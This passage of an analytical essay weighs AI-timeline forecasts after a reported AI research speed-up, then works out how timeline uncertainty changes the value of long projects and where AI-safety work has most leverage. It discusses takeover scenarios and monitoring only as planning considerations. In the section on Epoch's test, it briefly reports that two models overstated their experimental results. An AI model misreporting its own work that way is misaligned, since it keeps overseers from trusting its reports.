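| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

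The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because most runs that reach 1.7 take less than six months to get there from 1.2. The methods agree to within about a year and a half, but they rely heavily on one company's experience. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or METR misjudged its cause, several of these dates will be wrong together.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revisions were in the right direction but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his view in a podcast interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had long argued that AI is less useful because it can't learn as people do, but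 he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR in 2027, without a slowdown | More likely than not |
| Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |
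| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |

Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Even after seeing the same news, informed people gave central dates ranging from next year to fourteen years away, though some of that range comes from their forecasting different milestones.

### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

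Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the lab attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

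This counts against the idea that every leading company is accelerating, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which may have better AI for research or use it more. Google DeepMind's own account has also become less clear. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

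*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) directly tested the harder part of research. Two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

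METR also found that AI could not yet do the most important research alone, so the two results are compatible. AI can speed up researchers a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. Epoch's test is therefore weak evidence about the present speed-up, but it is a good reason to doubt that a company will soon prefer AI researchers to the best human ones. Extending a trend in speed-up to SAR assumes that AI will acquire the missing skills soon enough for the trend to continue.

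### How surprising was the result?

Suppose a forecaster had given the 1.7-fold speed-up a 20% chance instead of 4%. Because the speed-up happened, her log score would have been better by ln(0.20/0.04), or 1.61. If it had not happened, her score would have been worse by ln(0.96/0.80), or 0.18. The gain and the loss balance if events her model gives a 4% chance actually happen 0.18/(1.61 + 0.18), or about 10%, of the time. If they happen more often than that, she should give them 20% rather than 4%.

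In the experiments by Haran and colleagues, the 90% ranges that people stated directly were too narrow. Even in the most accurate of the three experiments, about 13% of the answers fell beyond each end of the range, assuming the misses were split evenly, instead of 5%. Those forecasters were members of the public, though, not specialists with a simulation. Also, a group that gives 4% to each of 25 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen on average, and readers will hear most about that one.

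The 4% may also exaggerate the surprise, because it concerned the true speed-up, while METR's figure is a noisy estimate. For a rough calculation, suppose the forecast for the true speed-up was a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.25 and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7. The median is reasonable because Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval, an estimate this noisy would have had about a 20% chance of coming out at 1.7 or higher.

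A forecaster who fully trusted that model should have moved only from 1.25 to about 1.34, or to about 1.5 if the redacted evidence halved METR's error. Moving to 1.7 means distrusting the model, as Lifland and colleagues did. They began looking for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their distrust may well be right, since the model's authors had already revised it several times. But if its authors will set the model aside after one noisy measurement, it was never good enough to support a 4% estimate.

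### Wider, earlier or narrower?

The November evidence mainly supports moving the centre of the distribution earlier. METR's result makes a short wait more likely, but only widening the distribution would also raise the chance of a very long wait, which nothing in the assessment supports. An earlier survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), indicates how far opinion had to move. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. METR's central estimate is below threefold, but it came more than two years before that deadline.

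Moving the median earlier usually narrows the distribution in years, even if the forecaster is no more confident. For example, shifting the lognormal with a 12-year median and an 80% interval from 3 to 48 years to a median of 1.5 years, with the same σ, gives an interval from 4.5 months to 6 years. The upper end is still 16 times the lower. A forecaster who claims more precision than this, such as a 90% probability that SAR will arrive in 2027, needs separate evidence that her errors have shrunk relative to the time remaining, and the record since 2025 suggests the opposite.

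She can also keep some weight on the view that METR's result doesn't lead to an explosion. Suppose she gives equal weight to two views. On the first, the acceleration is real and compounds, and SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2030. On the second, the acceleration is smaller or soon meets a bottleneck, and the chances are 10% and 40%. Her overall chances are then 35% and 65%. The second view contributes 30 of the 35 percentage points that remain after 2030, so her distribution has a long tail even though its median is in 2028 or 2029. This follows Ord's recommendation, because she shifts the early part of her distribution in response to new evidence while keeping a lot of probability on later dates.

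Forecasters can also be tested for the overreaction that Mowshowitz worries about. For a yes-or-no event, the test adds up the squares of all the changes in a forecaster's probability until the answer is known. If her forecasts are well calibrated, the total should average p(1 − p), where p is her first estimate. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, then 60%, 25% and 70%, has already reached 0.575, which suggests that she is reacting too strongly to news. One series can't prove it, and the test needs a fixed event with a fixed deadline. It doesn't work on medians for milestones whose definitions change, so forecasters who want their forecasts to be checkable should keep updating the probability of at least one unchanged event.

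### If governments or companies pause AI

Most of the forecasts from November assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though several of the forecasters want a slowdown. Christiano thinks companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. To predict actual dates, a forecaster has to include the chance that such proposals succeed.

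Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a pause that starts early in 2027 and delays SAR by exactly five years. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| SAR arrives | Without a pause | With a pause | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 55% | 0% | 38.5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 2029 to 2031 | 14% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 2032 | 3% | 55% | 18.6% |
| 2033 | 2% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 2034 to 2036 | 3% | 14% | 6.3% |
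| Later or never | 8% | 16% | 10.4% |

Unlike most mixtures of AI timelines, this one has two peaks. The median moves from 2027 to 2029, even though 2029 is one of the least likely of the next six years. Each year from 2029 to 2031 has only about a 3% chance, while 2032 has nearly 19%. SAR in 2027 is more likely than not without a pause, but the possibility of a pause brings its overall probability below 50%.

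If the pause could last anywhere from one to ten years, the second peak would flatten into a low plateau. The delay might also be shorter than the pause if companies kept accumulating chips and ideas during it. And governments are more likely to act when AI is visibly close to automating research, so a pause would mostly remove probability from the earliest dates. With the same 30% chance of a pause overall, the chance of SAR in 2027 would then be lower than 38.5%.

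The forecaster should publish both her overall forecast and her forecast assuming no pause. If 2028 ends without SAR and nobody has paused, she has learned that AI was harder to build than she thought. But if a pause has held since early 2027, she has learned almost nothing about how hard AI is to build.

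## What a wider distribution does to the value of a project

A project can go to plan and still do no good because transformative AI arrives before it finishes. How much this risk should count against a long project depends on the whole distribution of arrival dates. Widening the distribution lowers the value of some projects and raises the value of others.

### The survival formula

In the simplest case, a project does all of its good if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and none if it doesn't. Its expected value is

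V = B × S(t)

Here t is the time until the project finishes, S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, and B is the good the project does if it finishes in time.

Toby Ord applied this reasoning to writing a book in his essay for Forethought. He estimates a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published and then wait another year or more for it to influence people. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord had previously thought there was no longer time for him to write another one.

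B is the good the project would do if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the completion date, and the world may be very different by then. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead the field. A book that advises today's companies and officials could therefore lose much more than 20% of its value.

Ord also expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, so direct work on them does more good now. He thinks correcting for this sometimes matters more than correcting for the chance that a project comes too late. Suppose an author values a five-year book at 100 and direct safety work at 60. Allowing for the chance that the book comes too late reduces its value to 80, which is still higher. But if she valued the direct work as though the field were already as crowded as it will be in five years,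 and work done now is worth twice as much, its value is 120 and it is the better choice. Ord doesn't say how much more valuable work is now, and the difference probably varies a lot between types of work.

He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His reason is that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. On his forecast, a five-year project has to be 1.25 times as good as an immediate alternative to make up for the risk of finishing too late, and a ten-year project about 1.8 times as good. If the immediate work is worth twice as much because it is neglected, these thresholds rise to 2.5 and 3.5. An option that is several times better would often meet them, but not always, so his guess is reasonable.

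### Why widening cuts both ways

The next table shows the chance of finishing in time under four lognormal distributions. Raising σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, widens the distribution without moving its median.

| Project takes | Median 12 years, σ = 0.5 | Median 12 years, σ = 1.08 | Median 2 years, σ = 0.5 | Median 2 years, σ = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 99% | 92% | 74% |
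| 2 years | 100% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 96% | 79% | 3% | 20% |
| 12 years | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 30 years | 3% | 20% | 0% | 0.6% |

With a median of 12 years, widening the distribution raises the chance that AI arrives within five years from 4% to 21%, so a five-year project loses almost a fifth of its value. It also raises the chance that AI takes more than 30 years to arrive from 3% to 20%, which makes a 30-year project about six times as valuable. With a median of two years, the same widening raises a five-year project's chance of finishing before AI arrives from 3% to 20%.

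Widening the distribution therefore lowers the value of projects due before the median and raises the value of those due after it. A project due before the median has at least a 50% chance of finishing in time however wide the distribution is, so widening can at most halve its value. A project due long after the median can become many times more valuable, because its value is close to zero when the distribution is narrow. People who expect AI very soon therefore have the most to gain from checking whether their distribution is too narrow before they give up a long project.

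Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 forecasts illustrate the effect. They are for Automated Coder, which should come well before Ord's transformative AI, so they are too pessimistic for most projects. The last column comes from a lognormal distribution fitted to each forecaster's median and 90th percentile.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of no Automated Coder within five years |
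|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 5% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 34% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 42% |

Kokotajlo's figure is low because his median is early and his distribution is narrow. If he kept his median but made the late side of his distribution as wide as Halstead's, relative to the wait until the median, his figure would rise from 5% to 21%. A five-year project would then be worth about four times as much to him, even though he would still think an Automated Coder more likely than not to arrive by November 2027.

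The rule applies only when the median stays fixed. Averaging in a forecast with later dates also moves the median later, which can improve the prospects of every project.

### When the yearly hazard is uncertain

A result from environmental economics explains why long projects benefit so much from uncertainty. Economists use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present ones, and at a constant rate, benefits a few centuries away are worth almost nothing today. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that when the future rate is unknown, we should average the discount factors rather than the rates. A discount factor is the present value of one future dollar at a given rate. Over a long enough period, high rates shrink that value to almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the lowest rate.

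A hazard rate works the same way. If a yearly hazard h acts continuously, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which has the same form as a discount factor. A forecaster who is unsure of h should therefore average the survival probabilities, not the hazards.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 30% a year. The average is 16%, but the results are very different from those of a known hazard of 16%.

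| Year | Survival if the hazard is 2% or 30% | Survival if it is certainly 16% | Effective hazard in the uncertain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 85% | 14% |
| 5 | 56% | 45% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 43% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 34% | 4% | 2.1% |

(Compounding once a year instead gives 42% and 17% at year ten.) A ten-year project is worth more than twice as much when the hazard is uncertain. Of its 43% chance of finishing in time, 41 percentage points come from the case where the hazard is 2%, so whoever runs it should design it for a world in which AI is slow to arrive.

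Uncertainty raises survival at every date in this table because the table holds the average hazard fixed, so the median wait rises from 4.3 years to 6.9. The rule about the median applies to cases with the same median. A known hazard of about 10% a year would also have a median wait of 6.9 years. Compared with that, uncertainty lowers survival at year five from 60% to 56% and raises it at year ten from 36% to 43%, as the rule predicts.

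Economists have disputed how to apply Weitzman's argument to money, because the effective discount rate rises over time if they average projects' values at their end dates instead of their present values. That objection doesn't affect AI timelines, because there the forecaster is averaging probabilities of survival, as the law of total probability requires.

A limit that Weitzman noted does apply here. If the rate is known for an initial period and uncertain only afterwards, the value of anything later is still discounted at the full known rate for that period. Suppose forecasters agree on a 30% hazard for the next three years, and only then might it fall to 2%. The chance of getting through those three years is 41%, so a project that finishes ten years after them has an 18% chance of being in time. Uncertainty about the hazard in the 2030s therefore adds little to a project's value if the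 hazard is high over the next few years.

### Projects that don't pay off all at once

Few projects deliver everything on their last day. If a project has several payoffs, and payoff i comes at time tᵢ, doing good bᵢ if transformative AI has not arrived and aᵢ if it has, then

V = Σ [bᵢ × S(tᵢ) + aᵢ × (1 − S(tᵢ))]

A PhD is a common example. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), the MIT researcher Isola answers students who wonder how they can start a five-year degree when the world may change so much. Isola replies that a PhD student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, that the student can move when the frontier does, and that a student's work this year helps determine what AI can do next year. Isola also expects human expertise to matter for a long time, even if machines become smarter than people.

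The next table puts invented numbers on these points, using the wider distribution for each median.

| How the five-year PhD pays off | Median 12 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end, and only before transformative AI | 79% | 20% |
| Half in equal yearly parts, half at the end | 84% | 30% |
| The same, but the final half keeps 40% of its value after AI arrives | 88% | 46% |

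These details hardly matter to a student with a 12-year median, but they more than double the value of the degree for one with a two-year median. Most of the increase comes from the value that remains after AI arrives, which is also the hardest number to justify. Using 40% means assuming that people are still in charge and need human experts, so someone who thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is likely should use a much lower number.

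Working faster also helps more when timelines are short. Cutting a project from five years to three raises its chance of finishing in time from 79% to 90% with the 12-year median, and from 20% to 35% with the two-year median. Rushing is still worthwhile if it lowers quality by less than 12% in the first case and less than 44% in the second. Some work is hard to speed up, though. Isola thinks that becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it always has, because the human brain limits how fast people learn.

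### When to wait for more information

Someone unsure whether to start a long project could wait for better forecasts, but waiting would delay the project's completion, and the forecasts might not improve. When a reader asked about the date of Automated Coder, AI Futures Project replied that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average but could easily increase it.

Suppose a writer can either spend five years on a book, which is worth 100 if it comes out in time, or do direct work now, which is worth 50. The yearly hazard is again equally likely to be 2% or 30%, so the book has a 90% chance of coming out in time at the lower hazard and a 22% chance at the higher one.

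| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do the direct work now | 50 |
| Write the book whatever happens | 56 |
| Wait a year, learn the hazard, then choose | 63 |
| Start the book, learn the hazard after a year, and switch to direct work if it is 30% | 64 |
| Wait a year, learn only that AI hasn't arrived, then write the book | 53 |

Waiting is worthwhile here only because learning the hazard could change her choice. If all she learns is that a year has passed without transformative AI, the chance that the hazard is 2% rises only from 50% to 57%. She would still write the book, and she would lose three points by waiting. If learning the hazard took three years, waiting would also be worth only 53.

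Starting the book and being ready to abandon it is slightly better than waiting. She learns the same thing either way, and if the hazard turns out to be low, the book comes out a year sooner. This holds only if the direct work is still available after a year and she loses little by spending that year writing. Waiting is better for a project with a large upfront cost that she can't recover, such as a building or a move abroad.

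Ord thinks governments would be making a serious mistake if they waited for the uncertainty to go away. He expects it to last until the events begin, when only blunt, hurried measures will be left. A fixed delay to get a particular piece of evidence, such as evaluation results due in March, is easier to defend, provided the government has decided in advance how it would respond to each result.

### Wasted years and bad decisions

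A writer whose book came out a month after transformative AI would probably feel she had wasted five years. Ord accepts a 1 in 5 chance of feeling that way. He argues that people avoid projects that are well worth the risk because they fear regret: they imagine looking foolish and treat that as proof of a mistake.

Suppose a five-year project would do ten times as much good as the safe alternative if it finished in time, but has a 50% chance of being too late to help. Its expected value is five times that of the alternative. Someone who chooses the project has a 50% chance of regretting it, while someone who chooses the alternative may never find out what they gave up. A person trying to avoid visible regret would therefore reject the project, even if it could do a hundred times as much good as the alternative.

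The same caution applies to successes. Ord's examples of long projects include Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to effective charities. He and William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. He also hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but he is glad he went ahead. Both examples show how much a long project can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how likely such projects are to succeed, because he chose ones that worked, in years when AGI had not arrived.

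Starting a long project is a bad decision if the forecast behind it was unreasonable at the time, or if the payoff could not have justified the risk even under that forecast. Continuing the project after the forecast has changed is a separate mistake. The years already spent on it matter only because they reduce the work that remains.

### The book example after November 2026

Ord's 80% predates the November 2026 post in which Lifland and colleagues gave AI that beats top experts a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A book started in December 2026 would have its effect around December 2031. The November post's range ends four years before that, so the book's prospects depend on how the forecaster spreads the remaining probability over later years. The next table uses two lognormal distributions, the wider of which is about as wide as the late side of Halstead's August forecast.

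| Chance of top-expert AI before 2028 | Book in time, σ = 1.08 | Book in time, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15% | 32% |
| 50% | 8% | 20% |
| 65% | 4% | 11% |

The book's chance falls from Ord's 80% to between 4% and 32%. To beat an immediate alternative, the book would have to be at least 3 times as good in the most favourable case and 27 times as good in the least favourable, compared with 1.25 times at Ord's 80%. The width of the tail matters about as much as the near-term forecast, because the larger σ at least doubles the book's chance in every row.

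These figures are probably too low for a book whose deadline is transformative AI in Ord's sense, because that may come some time after AI first beats top experts. They also leave out the possibility of a pause in AI development. A 30% chance of a pause lasting beyond 2031 would raise the 15% to about 40%.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt the short forecasts. The first is that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but not that automated researchers will soon produce AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from other fields, which AI can't collect as quickly. The second is that the large speed-ups Anthropic's staff report are doubtful. By Tadepalli's calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best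 models. OpenAI's researchers were willing to give up far less, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. However, OpenAI asked them to compare frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2, not with having no AI at all, so the full speed-up must be larger. The first argument matters more to someone writing a book, because her deadline is transformative AI, not the automation of research.

An author who takes both sides seriously should use a weighted average of their survival probabilities. If she gives 80% of her weight to forecasts that imply a 10% chance that the book will be in time, and 20% to Ord's forecast, which implies an 80% chance, the average is 24%. Two thirds of that 24% comes from the view she thinks less likely, for the same reason that the lowest discount rate dominates in Weitzman's result.

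She could also write something shorter. On the 35% forecast with the smaller σ, a version that takes two years has a 43% chance of being in time, compared with 15% for the full book, so it would be the better choice even if it did only 40% as much good. On Ord's original forecast, it would have to do more than about five sixths as much good to be the better choice.

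## Which scenarios give safety work the most leverage

A project can finish in time and still do far more good in one scenario than in another. Leverage is the expected good that a piece of work does if a particular scenario is the true one. A scenario deserves attention in proportion to

probability of the scenario × leverage of the work in that scenario

The most likely arrival date is therefore not always the best one to plan for. Delaney (2026) points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probability of each date than to the leverage safety work would have.

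### When the least likely period matters most

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many of these may come years before or after any one milestone. He takes rough shares for four periods from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He assigns work aimed at the years before 2029 three times the leverage of work aimed at 2029 to 2036, and work aimed at later years a third as much.

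| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The years before 2029 move from last place to first, and the years after 2036 move from first to last. Levin admits that his leverage figures, which he adapted from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, may be totally wrong. But much smaller differences in leverage would also put the earliest period first. A leverage of 1.7 before 2029 and 0.6 after 2036 would be just enough.

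Levin applies the figures to someone choosing between a policy job and a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036. Based only on the shares of important decisions, the job's score is 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree's is 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. Including leverage raises the job's score to 90 but leaves the degree's at 63, because she would spend the most valuable years studying. The job scores higher whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the following years, so she doesn't need to trust the figure of three.

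### Forethought's three scenarios

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenge the common view that short timelines have the most leverage. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading US companies | Probably the US, but quite possibly China | The US and China about equally likely |
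| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, perhaps with a lot of human-level AI labour available for safety work |
| The world at that time | Much like early 2026, with limited use of AI outside software | Used to AI after years of living with it | AI deeply integrated into the economy |

They then separate two ways of improving the long-term future. Let S be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the expected value of the future if there is no takeover. V runs from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is S × V, and work that raises S by ΔS and V by ΔV adds

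ΔS × V + (S + ΔS) × ΔV

The first term is takeover impact, the gain from making a takeover less likely. It depends on how good the future would be without one, a factor people often leave out when they compare timelines. The second term is trajectory impact, the gain from making a future without takeover better, for example by preventing coups that use AI. That gain counts only if humanity avoids a takeover.

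### How good the future is without a takeover

To estimate V for each date, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all of the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. To reach such a future, humanity must get past four obstacles in the next century or so. Each probability in the table is conditional on AI not having taken over and on humanity having gotten past the obstacles in the rows above.

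| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
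| V, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor expects the risk of this from the US to fall over time and the risk from China to rise. For 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive lead over everyone else and, if it does get that lead, a 22% chance that a coup follows. That contributes 19 percentage points of risk. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration would follow about half the time, which adds 5 points. By 2045 the US contribution has fallen to about 2 points, because a slower takeoff and better preparation make coups harder, but China's has risen to 25.

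Other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and wars between great powers, matter little to the comparison, because a later date gives the world more time to prepare for them but also more years in which they could happen.

Values are good enough if they would develop into the right values after enough reflection. Taylor fears that people would lock in hastily chosen values if AI came very soon. MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, partly because he gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would have good enough values. The last obstacle covers people closing off moral questions too early, AI spreading false but persuasive ideologies, and groups with different values failing to reach bargains that would benefit them all. MacAskill has little confidence in his numbers for this obstacle.

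Dividing V for 2035 by V for another date shows how much more it is worth to prevent a takeover in 2035.

| Value of avoiding takeover in 2035, relative to | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 2045 | 1.93 | 1.58 |

By Taylor's figures, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should work on the 2027 scenario instead only if she could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. MacAskill's V for 2027 is about a fifth of Taylor's, but they rank the dates in the same order because the ratios don't depend on overall optimism.

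The ratio of 1.93 should be 1.75, because Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. The table also fits poorly with Forethought's conclusion that extreme power concentration is the main reason the future looks worse after a 2027 arrival. Extreme concentration accounts for a difference of only 5% in Taylor's estimates and 8% in MacAskill's. Values and reflection each account for more, though the figures for values are lower partly because of milder concentration of power, such as control by a hundred people.

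MacAskill and Taylor warn that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. Using Taylor's 2035 figures for values and reflection in the 2027 scenario too, which would raise them by eight and five percentage points, would shrink the advantage of 2035 to about 4%. MacAskill and Taylor consider including V more important than their estimates of it.

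### Direct work, funding and better futures

MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably aim at short timelines. An older model helps to explain why. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. Each doubling of the total then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one extra year of work adds less the larger the total is. He compares the value v of extra work on safety for AI that comes soon and AI that comes later:

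v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving soon (within 20 years) with AI arriving later (in 20 to 70 years). In their median estimates, the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later case and today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, while the later case would have received 10 times as much total work. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on the soon case was about three times as valuable.

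The result was fragile, since estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 would make work on the later case twice as valuable. Cotton-Barratt tried a second model in which work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to the total today keeps it 1% higher from then on. In that model, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

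The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the leverage in Forethought's scenarios. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the staff and funding for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If safety work has always grown at that rate and continues to, the total done by the end of 2035 will be 2.1 to 6 times the total done by the end of 2027. Extra work today would then reduce takeover risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, which exceeds both 1.29 and 1.54. Growth of about 5.5% a year would be enough to reach 1.54.

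This assumes the work is ready in time. When the note came out in January 2026, the 2027 scenario was almost two years away, and now it is about one year away. An 18-month project that had high leverage in that scenario now has almost none.

Funders are in a different position because they can save money for later. If a fund grows as fast as the field, it can pay for the same share of all safety work in 2035 as in 2027. It then has no advantage from acting early, and the higher value of the future after a 2035 arrival favours waiting. MacAskill and Taylor add that short timelines leave little time to train researchers or start organisations, so it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well. In a slower takeoff, a funder might be able to hire huge numbers of AI workers for safety projects. However, much of the money comes from investments in leading AI companies, and their share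 prices are more likely to crash at some point if timelines are long. The savings might therefore shrink in the scenario they were meant for.

For people trying to improve the future beyond ensuring survival, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios with long timelines, because humanity is more likely to avoid AI takeover in them. The field would have more resources and knowledge, and a slower takeoff would make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. They acknowledge one good reason to think otherwise, which is that today's AI learns from human writing and so understands human values well, while a later kind of AI might not.

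They give no figures for this recommendation. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the 2027 scenario and 85% in the 2045 one. An equal improvement to V is then worth 1.4 times as much in 2045, but this advantage disappears if people can achieve 30% less by then. A loss that large is easy to imagine, because the AI safety community now has close ties to the leading companies and would probably have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. The case for focusing on long timelines is therefore weaker than the case for direct work on short timelines.

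### The case for short timelines

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay on broad timelines, but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because he thought they were likely. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

His other reasons concern leverage. As Levin summarizes them in *Timelines to what?*, the first is that short timelines are more neglected, because more people will work on AI's risks later, as Ord also argued. The second is that existing projects will have more time to succeed if AI takes longer. The third is that short timelines are easier to target, because people already know which companies and governments are likely to matter and roughly how the AI will work. Greenblatt also argued that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more when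 the risk is higher, though he noted that this depends on how high one thinks the risk is.

Safety work may not become steadily less neglected as timelines lengthen. Kokotajlo asked about leverage in 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, and one answer was that very long timelines could be neglected too. They would probably include a slump in AI, after which people might stop thinking about safety or dismiss those who had warned about the risks.

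Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines tends to be useful even if timelines are long, while the reverse is less often true. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI agents might still help in 2035, but a programme for high-school students achieves little if AI automates research next year. Delaney similarly argues that people who prepare for an early arrival can change their plans if it doesn't happen, whereas people who prepare for a late one can't recover the time. Movement building is an exception because it depends on years of growth that nobody can compress at the end.

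Suppose a project aimed at short timelines does 10 units of good if timelines are short and 4 if they are long, while a project aimed at long timelines does 1 unit if they are short and 10 if they are long. The first project does more expected good whenever the chance of short timelines is above 40%, so someone who thinks long timelines are somewhat more likely could still be right to choose it.

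Much of this is compatible with the Forethought note, which also favours focusing on short timelines for direct work on takeover. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of all work should go to improving the future beyond survival, and that this work might have more leverage if timelines are long. He disagreed with both claims but was very uncertain.

Delaney also lists reasons to act on longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later, and some goals, such as certain international agreements, need many steps in sequence. He finds the case for acting on short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, a rule he calls very simplistic. Staff at AI companies should aim earlier and high-school students later, even if their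 forecasts are identical.

### When haste does harm

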